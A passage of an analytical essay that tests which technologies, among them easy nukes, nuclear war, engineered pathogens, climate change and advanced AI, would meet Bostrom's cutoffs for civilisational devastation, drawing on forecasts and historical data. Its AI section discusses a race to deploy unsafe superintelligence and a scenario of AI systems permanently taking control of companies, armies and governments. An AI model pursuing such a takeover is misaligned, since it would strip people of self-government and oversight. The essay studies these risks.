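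Hadshar and the institute list for comparison an estimate for AI, in which the probability falls similarly slowly across a much wider gap between cutoffs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a chance of about 14 per cent that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. A trillion dollars is roughly 1 per cent of a year's world output, the lowest step on the *Planetary Solvency* matrix. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5 per cent, so the probability fell by less than two-thirds between almost the mildest cutoff and the most severe.

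Specialists and superforecasters also disagreed more as the cutoff rose. For nuclear weapons, the specialists' median forecast was twice the superforecasters' at 10 per cent dead and seven times theirs at extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear conflict. For engineered pathogens, the two medians differed by a factor of 2.6 at 1 per cent dead, about 4 at 10 per cent and 100 at extinction. Forecasts of smaller disasters are therefore easier to use in an argument between people who disagree about extinction.

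The ratio also depends on the deadline. Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was 100 times as likely as AI-caused extinction by 2030, 24 times as likely by 2050, and 5.6 times as likely by 2100. For nuclear weapons, the ratio fell from 500 to 183 and then to 54 over the same dates. They evidently expected the worst outcomes to become possible later than the less severe ones.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower figures for AI risk, especially for extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put catastrophe by 2100 at 1.82 per cent, close to the median for all superforecasters, but put extinction at 0.088 per cent, less than a quarter of the corresponding median. Their ratio of catastrophe to extinction was 21, compared with 5.6 for all superforecasters. However, this fifth was only 16 people, and superforecasters may be good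 at guessing one another's views because they are a small community who talk to each other often.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Participants stopped updating these forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

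The superforecasters' figures for AI in the table depended on when they expected advanced AI. In the tournament, those who later answered a follow-up survey gave AI a 0.225 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100. In the survey, they gave it a 1 per cent chance, assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could cheaply replace human labour) arrived by 2070. Many of them would probably give higher figures now. Nobody asked them the same conditional question about AI killing 10 per cent of humanity, so it is unclear whether the ratio would change too.

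The check doesn't show which group to believe. Participants also overestimated progress in green technology. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk.

The institute does not claim that its experts were typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned with human extinction, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The organisers also gave participants earlier estimates of AI risk to read, several of them 5 per cent, so the 2022 answers aren't fully independent of older ones.

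A question's wording can matter even more. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who stated the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") gave answers about a million times lower than those who used percentages. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1 per cent because it looks small. Superforecasters are more used to tiny probabilities, but nobody knows how much of the effect remains for them. If some remains, the true ratios between the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction are larger than the tables suggest, because rounding up inflates the smallest probabilities most.

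*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the institute's researchers, presents the main results. It reports that four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, hardly changed anyone's mind. The researchers think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they had been looking for support for what they already believed. Participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

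A later project by the institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

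The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a broader objection. It allows forecasting as an academic exercise, but argues that governments need a justification that sceptics could accept before they impose burdensome policies based on such forecasts. Bostrom's remedies would be among the most burdensome policies anyone has proposed. The objection is strongest for extinction, which has no precedent. For disasters that kill a few per cent of humanity, forecasters can learn from past wars and epidemics, and researchers have tried to extrapolate from these to larger disasters.

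### From 10 to 15 per cent

None of these forecasters estimated the chance of killing 15 per cent of humanity. A common way to get from one cutoff to another is a power law, in which the chance that a disaster kills more than a share *x* is

*P(more than x) = C × x^(−α)*

Here the constant *C* sets how common such disasters are, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger ones become rarer. This α is unrelated to the one in Greaves's definition. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 15 per cent multiplies the probability by 1.5^(−α), so it falls by about 18 per cent if α is 0.5 and by a third if α is 1. The formula describes the size of a single disaster, but it also works well for the chance of at least one by 2100 when that chance is small.

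Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found an exponent of about 0.53. The paper reports it as 1.53 because it describes the chance of each particular size, for which the exponent is one higher. With an exponent of 0.53, raising the cutoff from 10 to 15 per cent cuts the probability by 19 per cent. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb's *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020) studied 72 epidemics over 2,500 years and also found an exponent below 1. Clauset counted battle deaths but not civilian deaths, and no war in his data came near to killing a tenth of humanity. At least two of Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, probably killed more than that, but their death tolls are very uncertain, so the evidence around 15 per cent comes from a few poorly recorded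 epidemics.

The forecasts also imply values for the exponent α. The tournament's participants estimated the chances that a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent and more than 10 per cent of humanity. Superforecasters gave 3.63 and 1 per cent for natural pathogens, which implies an α of 0.56, and 4 and 0.8 per cent for engineered ones, which implies 0.70. The estimates from biologists and health-security specialists imply 0.98 for natural pathogens and 0.53 for engineered ones. In the 2008 survey, the drop in probability between a million and a billion deaths implies an α of only about 0.2 for nuclear war, so respondents apparently thought that a nuclear war that killed a million people would have about a one in three chance of killing a billion.

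The table applies exponents of 0.5 and 1 to the tournament's overall figures for catastrophe.

| Cutoff | Superforecasters, α = 0.5 | Superforecasters, α = 1 | Experts, α = 0.5 | Experts, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (as forecast) | 9 per cent | 9 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 7.3 per cent | 6.0 per cent | 16.3 per cent | 13.3 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 12.6 per cent | 8.0 per cent |
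| 100 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 6.3 per cent | 2.0 per cent |

Raising the cutoff from 10 to 15 per cent lowers the probability by a fifth to a third. The choice of forecasters matters more, because the experts' probability is more than double the superforecasters' at any cutoff if both groups have the same α.

The bottom row seems to fit the forecasts of extinction very well, but this is partly luck. Superforecasters said 1 per cent, close to the result for an α of 1, and experts said 6 per cent, close to the result for an α of 0.5. However, a power law has no upper limit, while deaths cannot exceed the population. If α is 0.5, the model implies the impossible result that 71 per cent of the disasters that kill more than 100 per cent of humanity kill more than 200 per cent.

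The problem is clearer for individual hazards. If the superforecasters' estimates for natural pathogens kept falling at the same rate above the 10 per cent threshold as below it, the chance of extinction would be 0.28 per cent. Their actual forecast was about 150 times lower, and their forecast for engineered pathogens was 16 times lower than the same method would give. Killing the last survivors is presumably much harder than killing the first tenth of humanity, because they live in remote places or are immune. The specialists did not expect this to reduce the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens. Extrapolating from their forecasts at the 1 and 10 per cent thresholds gives a 0.9 per cent chance of extinction, and they forecast 1 per cent.

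One way to repair the model is to cut it off at 100 per cent, so that the probability falls smoothly to zero there. Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 per cent then lowers the probability by 27 per cent if α is 0.5 and by 37 per cent if α is 1, instead of 18 and 33 per cent without the cutoff. But this version gives extinction a probability of zero, so it can't be used for comparisons that involve extinction.

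Cirillo and Taleb instead rescale death tolls so that the measured size of a disaster grows without limit as the toll approaches the whole population, and they fit the power law to the rescaled sizes. This hardly changes the estimates at lower cutoffs. Starting from the superforecasters' 9 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, the chance of killing 15 per cent, Bostrom's cutoff, is 7.2 per cent if α is 0.5 and 5.8 per cent if α is 1. The chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors is 0.8 per cent if α is 0.5 and 0.07 per cent if α is 1. Uncertainty about α therefore changes the estimate for extinction more than tenfold, compared with about a fifth at Bostrom's cutoff.

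## Which technologies count as black balls under each metric

Even an accurate forecast can't determine whether a technology is a black ball, because forecasters allow for the chance that nobody will build it or that governments will contain it. Bostrom instead asks what would happen if development continued and the semi-anarchic default condition persisted. On that assumption, a technology is a black ball only if the harm it causes is extremely likely and large enough to count as devastation. Some technologies meet only one of these conditions.

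### Ease of use and deaths per attack

Bostrom describes a trade-off for weapons that individuals or small groups could use. The more damage one attack does, the harder it can be to carry out while the world still counts as vulnerable. A weapon of moderate power could therefore open a Type-1 vulnerability if almost anyone could use it, and a far deadlier one could do so even if it took a small team some effort. In either case,

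*total deaths = successful attacks × deaths per attack*

With 8.3 billion people alive, the number of successful attacks needed to reach each of the three common cutoffs is as follows.

| Deaths per attack | 10 per cent of humanity | 15 per cent | 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8,300 | 12,450 | 20,750 |
| 1 million | 830 | 1,245 | 2,075 |
| 5 million | 166 | 249 | 415 |
| 300 million | 3 | 5 | 7 |
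| 2 billion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top row roughly fits Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes", small bombs that each take five people a year to build. Killing 15 per cent of humanity with them would take 12,450 teams, all of them successful, and more than 62,000 person-years of work.

In "moderately easy bio-doom", where the same work yields a pathogen that kills billions, a single success passes the 15 per cent cutoff. It might not pass the 25 per cent cutoff, because 2 billion deaths are 24 per cent of humanity. Bostrom also mentions a milder possibility, a discovery in synthetic biology that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. At 300 million deaths each, five attacks would pass the 15 per cent cutoff.

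The leading example, "easy nukes", is harder to classify. Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of individuals would each destroy at least one city. If 500 of them each killed a million people, 6 per cent of humanity would die. That is a larger share than the Second World War killed, but well short of the 15 per cent threshold.

He reaches "hundreds" by assuming that a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do this, whether from hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity. At a million deaths per attack, one successful attacker per 10 million people would kill 10 per cent of humanity, one per 6.7 million would kill 15 per cent, and one per 4 million would kill 25 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate to within a factor of 2.5, so the choice among these cutoffs matters less than the guess about that rate.

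The two kinds of weapon also differ in how they make devastation "extremely likely". If attackers act independently, the number of attacks will be close to its average. With an average of 1,400 successful attacks, a total of at least 1,245 is practically certain, and with an average of 1,100 it is practically impossible. For a pathogen that needs only one success, the chance of devastation is

*1 − e^(−λ)*

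where λ (lambda) is the average number of successes over the period. If one team succeeded every two years on average, the chance would be 95 per cent after six years, which fits Bostrom's expectation that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

Real attackers would not act independently. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack would make the idea familiar and attract imitators. It would also make people leave cities, so later attacks would kill fewer people.

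### Whether there are enough large cities

City sizes limit how many attacks could kill a million people each. According to the United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (UN DESA, 2025), 45 per cent of humanity lives in cities, but 96 per cent of the world's 12,000 cities have fewer than a million inhabitants.

| Inhabitants | Number of cities | Share of humanity | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
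| 10 million or more | 33 | 7.6 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 5 to 10 million | 49 | 4.0 per cent | 11.6 per cent |
| 1 to 5 million | 429 | 10.7 per cent | 22.3 per cent |
| 250,000 to 1 million | 1,822 | 10.2 per cent | 32.5 per cent |
| 50,000 to 250,000 | 9,807 | 12.2 per cent | 44.7 per cent |

Killing everyone in the 82 largest cities would pass a 10 per cent cutoff but not a 15 per cent one. Killing everyone in all 511 cities of a million or more would pass a 15 per cent cutoff but not a 25 per cent one.

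Hundreds of attacks could reach Bostrom's cutoff of 15 per cent of humanity if each one killed everyone in a large city, since the 220 or so largest cities hold at least that share of the world's people. But the 33 largest cities average 19 million people each, and even a large hydrogen bomb would leave many survivors in a city of that size. At a million deaths per attack, attackers would have to hit the big cities repeatedly until about two-thirds of their inhabitants were dead.

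Uncoordinated attackers would probably choose targets less efficiently. Suppose each attacker struck the place where they lived and killed everyone there, up to a million people. Because most people live in towns, villages and smaller cities, the average attack would kill under 300,000 people, and killing 15 per cent of the world's population would take more than 4,000 attacks.

Easy nukes, Bostrom's main example of a black ball, could still count as devastation because of indirect deaths, mainly from famine if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun. The case is much clearer under the output benchmark. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and stop using electricity and glass. World output would surely fall by more than half and stay down for as long as the ban was necessary.

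### Nuclear weapons as they are

In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fisheries modellers estimated direct deaths and famine for six hypothetical nuclear wars. Five were between India and Pakistan, and the sixth was between the United States and Russia and also hit China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain.

The modellers assumed that bombs would set cities on fire and that the fires would lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. They simulated the resulting loss of sunlight and warmth, and then the harvests and fish catches. They then calculated how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year if no country exported food, if people ate half of the grain now fed to livestock, and if everyone who was fed got 1,911 kilocalories a day. The shares below are of the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion.

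| Weapons and yield | Direct deaths | Share | People without food | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 0.4 per cent | 255 million | 3.8 per cent |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 0.8 per cent | 926 million | 13.8 per cent |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 per cent | 1.43 billion | 21.3 per cent |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 1.9 per cent | 2.08 billion | 31.1 per cent |
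| 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.4 per cent | 2.51 billion | 37.5 per cent |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.4 per cent | 5.34 billion | 79.7 per cent |

None of these wars reaches even a 10 per cent cutoff on direct deaths. The largest directly kills about the same share of humanity as the 1918 influenza did on the highest estimate. When famine deaths are included, the second war passes 10 per cent, the third passes 15 and the fourth passes 25. The second war falls just short of Bostrom's benchmark, at 14.6 per cent, even if all its direct deaths are added to its famine deaths.

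In the five modelled wars between India and Pakistan, each bomb directly kills between 200,000 and about 500,000 people, so a million deaths per attack is a generous assumption. A few hundred easy nukes could still pass the cutoff through famine. But the simulations put all the soot into the air within a week, and attacks spread over several years would probably cool the planet less at any one time.

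The famine figures depend heavily on what people do with the remaining food. In all but the largest war, the modellers found there would be enough for everyone if people shared it equally, wasted none and ate all the crops that now feed livestock. For 500 bombs of 100 kilotons, the number of people without food could therefore range from zero to 2.5 billion. Equal sharing is very unlikely, since hundreds of millions of people are undernourished today although the world grows enough food. But the higher figure assumes a complete end to the food trade, which is also extreme.

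Sharing food could not prevent mass starvation in the largest war. Crop calories would fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years, and an estimated 5.1 billion people would still be without food even if households wasted nothing. The model does not include some things that would help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light. It also excludes shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet radiation, which would make matters worse.

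### The dispute over soot

All the famine estimates depend on soot reaching the stratosphere. As Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists largely agree that a large amount of soot there would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would reach it. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while researchers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, generally don't.

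Ross attributes much of the split to institutional interests. If even a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own population, a strategy that relies on striking first makes little sense, and the laboratories benefit from spending on such strategies. That interest is a reason to examine the laboratories' work carefully, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. Ross accepts that criticism of the civilian researchers is not always dubious, and that these researchers acknowledge many unknowns themselves.

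Wildfires provide some physical evidence for the mechanism. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires produced at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot, while the smallest war in the table would have to produce 5 million tonnes, 250 times as much, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

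The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes, so its report gives no death toll to compare with a threshold. Uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosion to the harvest, and the committee found that knowledge was weakest about the fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. It is unclear how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns, and how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rises.

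The committee also questioned the size of the wars in earlier studies. Some studies used tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have, and others assumed that an adversary would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The National Academies propose that future modellers start from wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and from a single detonation. The largest of these has fewer than half as many warheads as the largest war in the table. Radioactive fallout was outside the committee's remit, so its review may leave out a significant source of deaths.

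A nuclear war between the great powers would meet Bostrom's cutoff for deaths if the civilian modellers are roughly right about soot. It would probably fall short if the weapons laboratories are right and fallout and social collapse killed relatively few people. A United Nations panel expects to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

### Harm if war happens, and the chance of war

The output metric gives a more robust result for the largest war. The seven countries it hits produce more than half of the world's output at market exchange rates, and the collapse of trade would reduce output elsewhere, so a fall of over 50 per cent is plausible even without cooling. It is less certain that the fall would last more than a decade. India and Pakistan together produce only about 4 per cent of world output, so a war between them could halve world output only by causing a worldwide famine or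 financial collapse.

The same simulations give some reason to expect recovery. In the largest war, about 1.4 billion people would still have food. Australia's wheat would suffer little, so the country could feed its people even then, though the modellers expect refugees to go there. Recovery would start from a much better position in a country with working universities, mines and power stations than in scattered farming villages.

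The probability of nuclear war is a separate matter from the harm it would cause. Bostrom calls the actual invention of nuclear weapons a gray ball because bombs are hard to make, but that does not settle how likely the states that have them are to use them. In a note, he reports that President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. This is alarming for a single crisis, but it is not "extremely likely". Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a much lower chance, 4 to 8 per cent, that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

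The probability of devastation could change without any change in the weapons. Nuclear strategists widely believe that relations between the superpowers became more stable in the mid-1960s, once each side could retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because its submarines were hard to find. Before that, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Both sides would then have a strong incentive to strike first, and the same warheads would be a Type-2a vulnerability.

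He adds that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones are already threatening to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. If so, a better way of finding submarines might be the invention that turns nuclear weapons from a gray ball into a black one. It would kill nobody by itself, so a metric applied to each invention separately would not count it as a black ball.

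### Engineered pathogens

Nobody has released an engineered pathogen that caused a pandemic on this scale, so there is no death toll from which to start. The arithmetic is simple, however:

*share killed = share infected × share of the infected who die*

The 1918 influenza is usually estimated to have infected about 500 million people, roughly a third of humanity, although some estimates exceed half. If 17 to 100 million of them died, the virus killed roughly 3 to 20 per cent of the people it infected. A new disease that infected a third of humanity would have to kill 30 per cent of the infected to reach a 10 per cent cutoff, 45 per cent to reach Bostrom's 15 per cent, and 75 per cent to reach 25 per cent.

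As deaths from a pandemic rise, people stay at home and governments close borders, which reduces the number infected. Vaccines and treatments would also reduce deaths if they arrived in time. A disease could still kill 15 per cent of the world's population, but estimates of how likely this is are mostly forecasters' judgments. In a 2022 tournament, for example, forecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8 to 3 per cent.

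A black ball here would have to make such a disease easy to produce. Some groups would be willing to use the disease as a weapon. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The main protection is therefore that the work is difficult and relatively few people have the skills and equipment. He suggests keeping it that way by requiring background checks, licensing amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy synthesis machines. These measures would reduce the number of people able to attack but wouldn't change the number of deaths from a successful attack.

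Lost output gives a different classification from deaths, because one short pandemic that left factories intact would probably not halve output for a decade, though repeated releases could. The classification under the other two metrics depends on how many people survived and whether they could prevent another release. A virus that made everyone infertile would meet the threshold for lost long-run potential but not the one for share of people killed.

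### Greenhouse-gas emissions

A large nuclear war would do enormous harm, but its probability is disputed. Emissions are already warming the planet, and the dispute is about how much harm the warming will do.

Bostrom doesn't treat actual climate change as a clear case of devastation. He cites typical forecasts of 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 without significant action, and expects the effects to be bad on balance. His example of a Type-2b vulnerability is a hypothetical climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, with warming of 15 or 20°C. He adds that a civilizational threat might also require that people be unable to cool the planet artificially.

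Bostrom doubts that the Earth could have been so sensitive, since carbon dioxide levels were about ten times higher in the Cambrian period and complex life still evolved. A more realistic version uses a gas that is rare in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons, which industry once used widely, trap far more heat per kilogram than carbon dioxide. Governments phased them out because they damaged the ozone layer, but in this variant they might have been useful on a much larger scale and might have warmed the planet after a long delay.

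To meet the death benchmark by 2100, actual warming would have to kill 15 per cent of today's population. That would take about 17 million extra deaths every year, raising current deaths from all causes by roughly a quarter. The Lancet Commission of 2026 estimated that limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent the loss of 1.89 billion years of healthy life. If 15 per cent of humanity died and each victim had 40 years left, the world would lose about 50 billion years of life, or 26 times as much. The commission's figure covers the benefit of meeting one target, not the total harm of climate change, and it may leave out the worst cases. But the true harm would have to be many times larger than that figure to reach the benchmark, probably through the failure of several major harvests at once.

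Published estimates of lost output are relative to a world without climate damage, so only the harshest damage curves would cut world output to half its present level. On the remaining metrics, most analysts expect civilization to survive 3°C of warming, and Ord's 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change is far below any cutoff for losing long-run potential, though Kemp disputes such estimates.

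### Advanced AI

Bostrom discusses AI mainly in his notes. One note describes a race to build superintelligent machines in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. He classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability because the developers have an incentive to impose the risk on everyone else.

In another note, Bostrom considers rulers who would be willing to kill much of their own population. Today this would usually cause revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the workers. Such a massacre could then pass the 15 per cent cutoff while output barely fell. Bostrom thinks the incentive to kill would probably weaken too, since a ruler with that technology could stay in power without killing people and could afford to give everybody a high standard of living.

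Estimates of how much harm advanced AI would do are mostly probabilities of outcomes that survey designers chose in advance, such as the 2022 tournament's 2 and 12 per cent for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. These figures don't show that AI would be a gray ball in Bostrom's sense, because forecasters were free to assume that governments would intervene. They also can't be used to calculate a typical death toll, and an average would be no use to someone who expects AI to kill either everybody or few people.

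People worry about outcomes other than mass death. Suppose AI systems gradually take over companies, armies and governments, and people can never regain control, but nobody dies as a result. People might live comfortably, and output might grow faster than ever. This outcome would score zero on the share of people killed and would look like a success if measured by output.

Under the long-run potential metric, the result depends on what the systems would do with the future. If the future under their control were worth 30 per cent of what people could otherwise expect, with extinction counted as zero, the loss would be 70 per cent. That would be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's 50 per cent cutoff but not her 90 per cent one. If it were worth 60 per cent, the loss would fall below both cutoffs. Nobody can yet say what such systems would value, so estimates of the future's worth under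 their control are largely guesses.

Whether a permanent loss of control counts as non-recovery depends on what recovery means. If it means having an industrial economy, civilization would never have lost it, but if it means that people govern themselves, non-recovery is certain. Bostrom's definition of devastation is also ambiguous here. An evaluator who compares only deaths and income would not find the outcome "at least as bad as" either benchmark, while one who puts great weight on self-government might.

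### The technologies compared

The table assumes that the event in each row happens and judges its harm. The cutoffs are 15 per cent of humanity killed, a halving of output from its present level for more than a decade, and a loss of half the expected value of the future. No author discussed here has set a cutoff for non-recovery, so the table uses a 10 per cent chance that industry does not return within a thousand years. The last column covers the probability condition. For imagined technologies, whether it is met depends on the story.

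| Technology and event | Share killed | Output | Long-run potential | Non-recovery | Extremely likely by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising strangelets (imagined) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Easy nukes (imagined) | Depends on deaths per attack and famine | Passes | Depends on whether anyone finds a defence | Passes, as rebuilding revives the weapon | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes (imagined) | Fails | Depends on whether people abandon cities | Fails | Fails | Probably not |
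| Moderately easy bio-doom (imagined) | Passes | Depends on repeated releases | Depends on the number of survivors | Depends on repeated releases | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons: war between great powers | Depends on soot | Depends on the speed of rebuilding | Depends on the chance of recovery | Depends on industry outside the war zone | No, though the probability is disputed |
| Nuclear weapons: war between India and Pakistan | Depends on soot and food trade | Depends on soot and food trade | Fails | Fails | No |
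| Engineered pathogens: severe pandemic | Depends on spread and fatality | Depends on duration | Depends on the number of survivors | Depends on the number of survivors | Depends on how easy they become to make |
| Emissions: about 3°C by 2100 | Depends on harvest failures | Depends on the damage curve | Fails | Fails | Warming is likely, but harm on this scale is uncertain |
| Emissions: 15 to 20°C (imagined) | Passes | Passes | Depends on whether any region stays habitable | Passes | Yes |
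| Advanced AI: everyone dies | Passes | Depends on whether machine output counts | Depends on the value of what replaces people | Passes | Disputed |
| Advanced AI: permanent loss of control, few deaths | Fails | Fails | Depends on the systems' aims | Depends on whether recovery includes self-government | Disputed |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. A war between India and Pakistan does not meet the non-recovery threshold because several billion people and most of the world's industry would survive it, but it could if the resulting famine caused wars elsewhere. The easy-nukes entry for non-recovery assumes that, for a thousand years, survivors would find neither a defence against the weapon nor an effective way to police it. Bostrom points out that the danger could also outlast the ability to build bombs if people had stockpiled many of them.

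Strangelets, Bostrom's example of a physics experiment that destroys the planet, are the only case that counts as a black ball under every metric. In that scenario everyone is certain to die and nothing is left, which exceeds any cutoff. For each of the other imagined inventions, and for the AI that kills everyone, the classification depends on an unanswered question under at least one metric. Physicists who have analysed the strangelet scenario consider its probability negligible.

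The most robust classification of a real technology is that nuclear weapons are not a black ball. This is true on all four metrics as long as "extremely likely" means well above one half, because the probability of nuclear war is too low, however severe the war would be. If the probability cutoff were much lower, or if a new technology made a first strike safe, nuclear weapons would be a black ball on at least one metric. Which metrics would depend on how much soot reached the stratosphere and how quickly the survivors could rebuild.

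## How cutoffs are chosen, and whether 15 per cent is arbitrary

The comparison of technologies used Bostrom's cutoff of 15 per cent for deaths, but his reasons for setting the cutoff below extinction don't explain why it should be 15 per cent in particular. Some people who chose similar cutoffs recorded their reasons more clearly.

### Assured destruction

In the 1960s the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had to decide how many nuclear weapons were enough. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). McNamara's adviser William Kaufmann recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that McNamara kept asking him what the ceiling was.

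McNamara's policy of assured destruction required the United States to be able to absorb a surprise Soviet attack and still destroy fixed shares of the Soviet population and industry. He first set these at 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and later lowered them to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, former analysts in McNamara's department, explained the policy in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). An *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian summarises their argument that extra warheads brought sharply diminishing returns. The table gives their estimates for retaliation with one-megaton warheads. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many more people each extra hundred warheads would kill.

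| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15 per cent | 59 per cent | 37 million |
| 200 | 52 million | 21 per cent | 72 per cent | 15 million |
| 400 | 74 million | 30 per cent | 76 per cent | 11 million |
| 800 | 96 million | 39 per cent | 77 per cent | 5.5 million |
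| 1,200 | 109 million | 44 per cent | 77 per cent | 3.3 million |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47 per cent | 77 per cent | 1.8 million |

Industrial damage levels off abruptly after 200 warheads, but the rise in deaths slows gradually, so the death figures give no particular reason to choose 20 to 25 per cent as the cutoff. The cutoff for industry hardly mattered, because a force that could kill a fifth of the population would also have destroyed about 70 per cent of industry. McNamara required both kinds of damage, so the harder condition determined the size of the force, whereas Bostrom's threshold is set by the easier of his two benchmarks.

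Diminishing returns show where further destruction becomes expensive, but not how much would deter an enemy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, Enthoven and Smith described the cutoff as McNamara's judgment, which two presidents accepted and Congress did not dispute. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* uses a much lower standard of 10 million Russian dead, about 5 per cent of the Soviet population. It warns that Soviet leaders might strike anyway if they thought waiting risked far worse damage. On that reasoning, the damage needed to deter an attack depends on the crisis, so no fixed percentage would be right for all crises.

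McNamara's cutoff probably helped him resist demands for a larger American force more than it determined the force's size. In a 1967 speech he said that 400 warheads could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry, and that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Some of the surplus was there in case weapons failed or Soviet defences shot them down. But Bundy thought that McNamara had chosen 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would accept that number as large enough, and that he could not have shown that he needed that many.

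Bostrom's figure of 15 per cent appears in the table by coincidence, as the toll from 100 warheads, and McNamara wanted the ability to inflict a higher one. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14 per cent of its population, and its government survived. The Soviet Union had help from allies, which a devastated world would not have, but the example suggests that losing about 15 per cent of its people does not automatically cause a society to break down.

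### The asteroid search

The American planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison gave a more physical reason for their cutoff in *Impacts on the Earth by Asteroids and Comets* (1994). They defined a globally catastrophic impact as one that would disrupt farming worldwide and kill more than a quarter of humanity, directly or indirectly.

Smaller asteroids do regional damage, but above a certain size, an impact throws so much dust into the stratosphere that it dims the sun and harvests fail everywhere. The expected death toll jumps from millions to over a billion within a fairly narrow range of sizes. If the jump is that steep, a cutoff of 15 or 35 per cent would separate large impacts from small ones at almost the same asteroid size as a cutoff of 25 per cent.

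Chapman and Morrison's best estimate was that an asteroid had to be 1.5 to 2 kilometres across to kill a quarter of the world's population, but they thought the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 kilometres. They estimated that an impact at this threshold happened about once in 500,000 years. A quarter of the 5.6 billion people then alive was 1.4 billion, so the average toll was about 2,800 deaths a year, and each person's annual risk was about one in 2 million.

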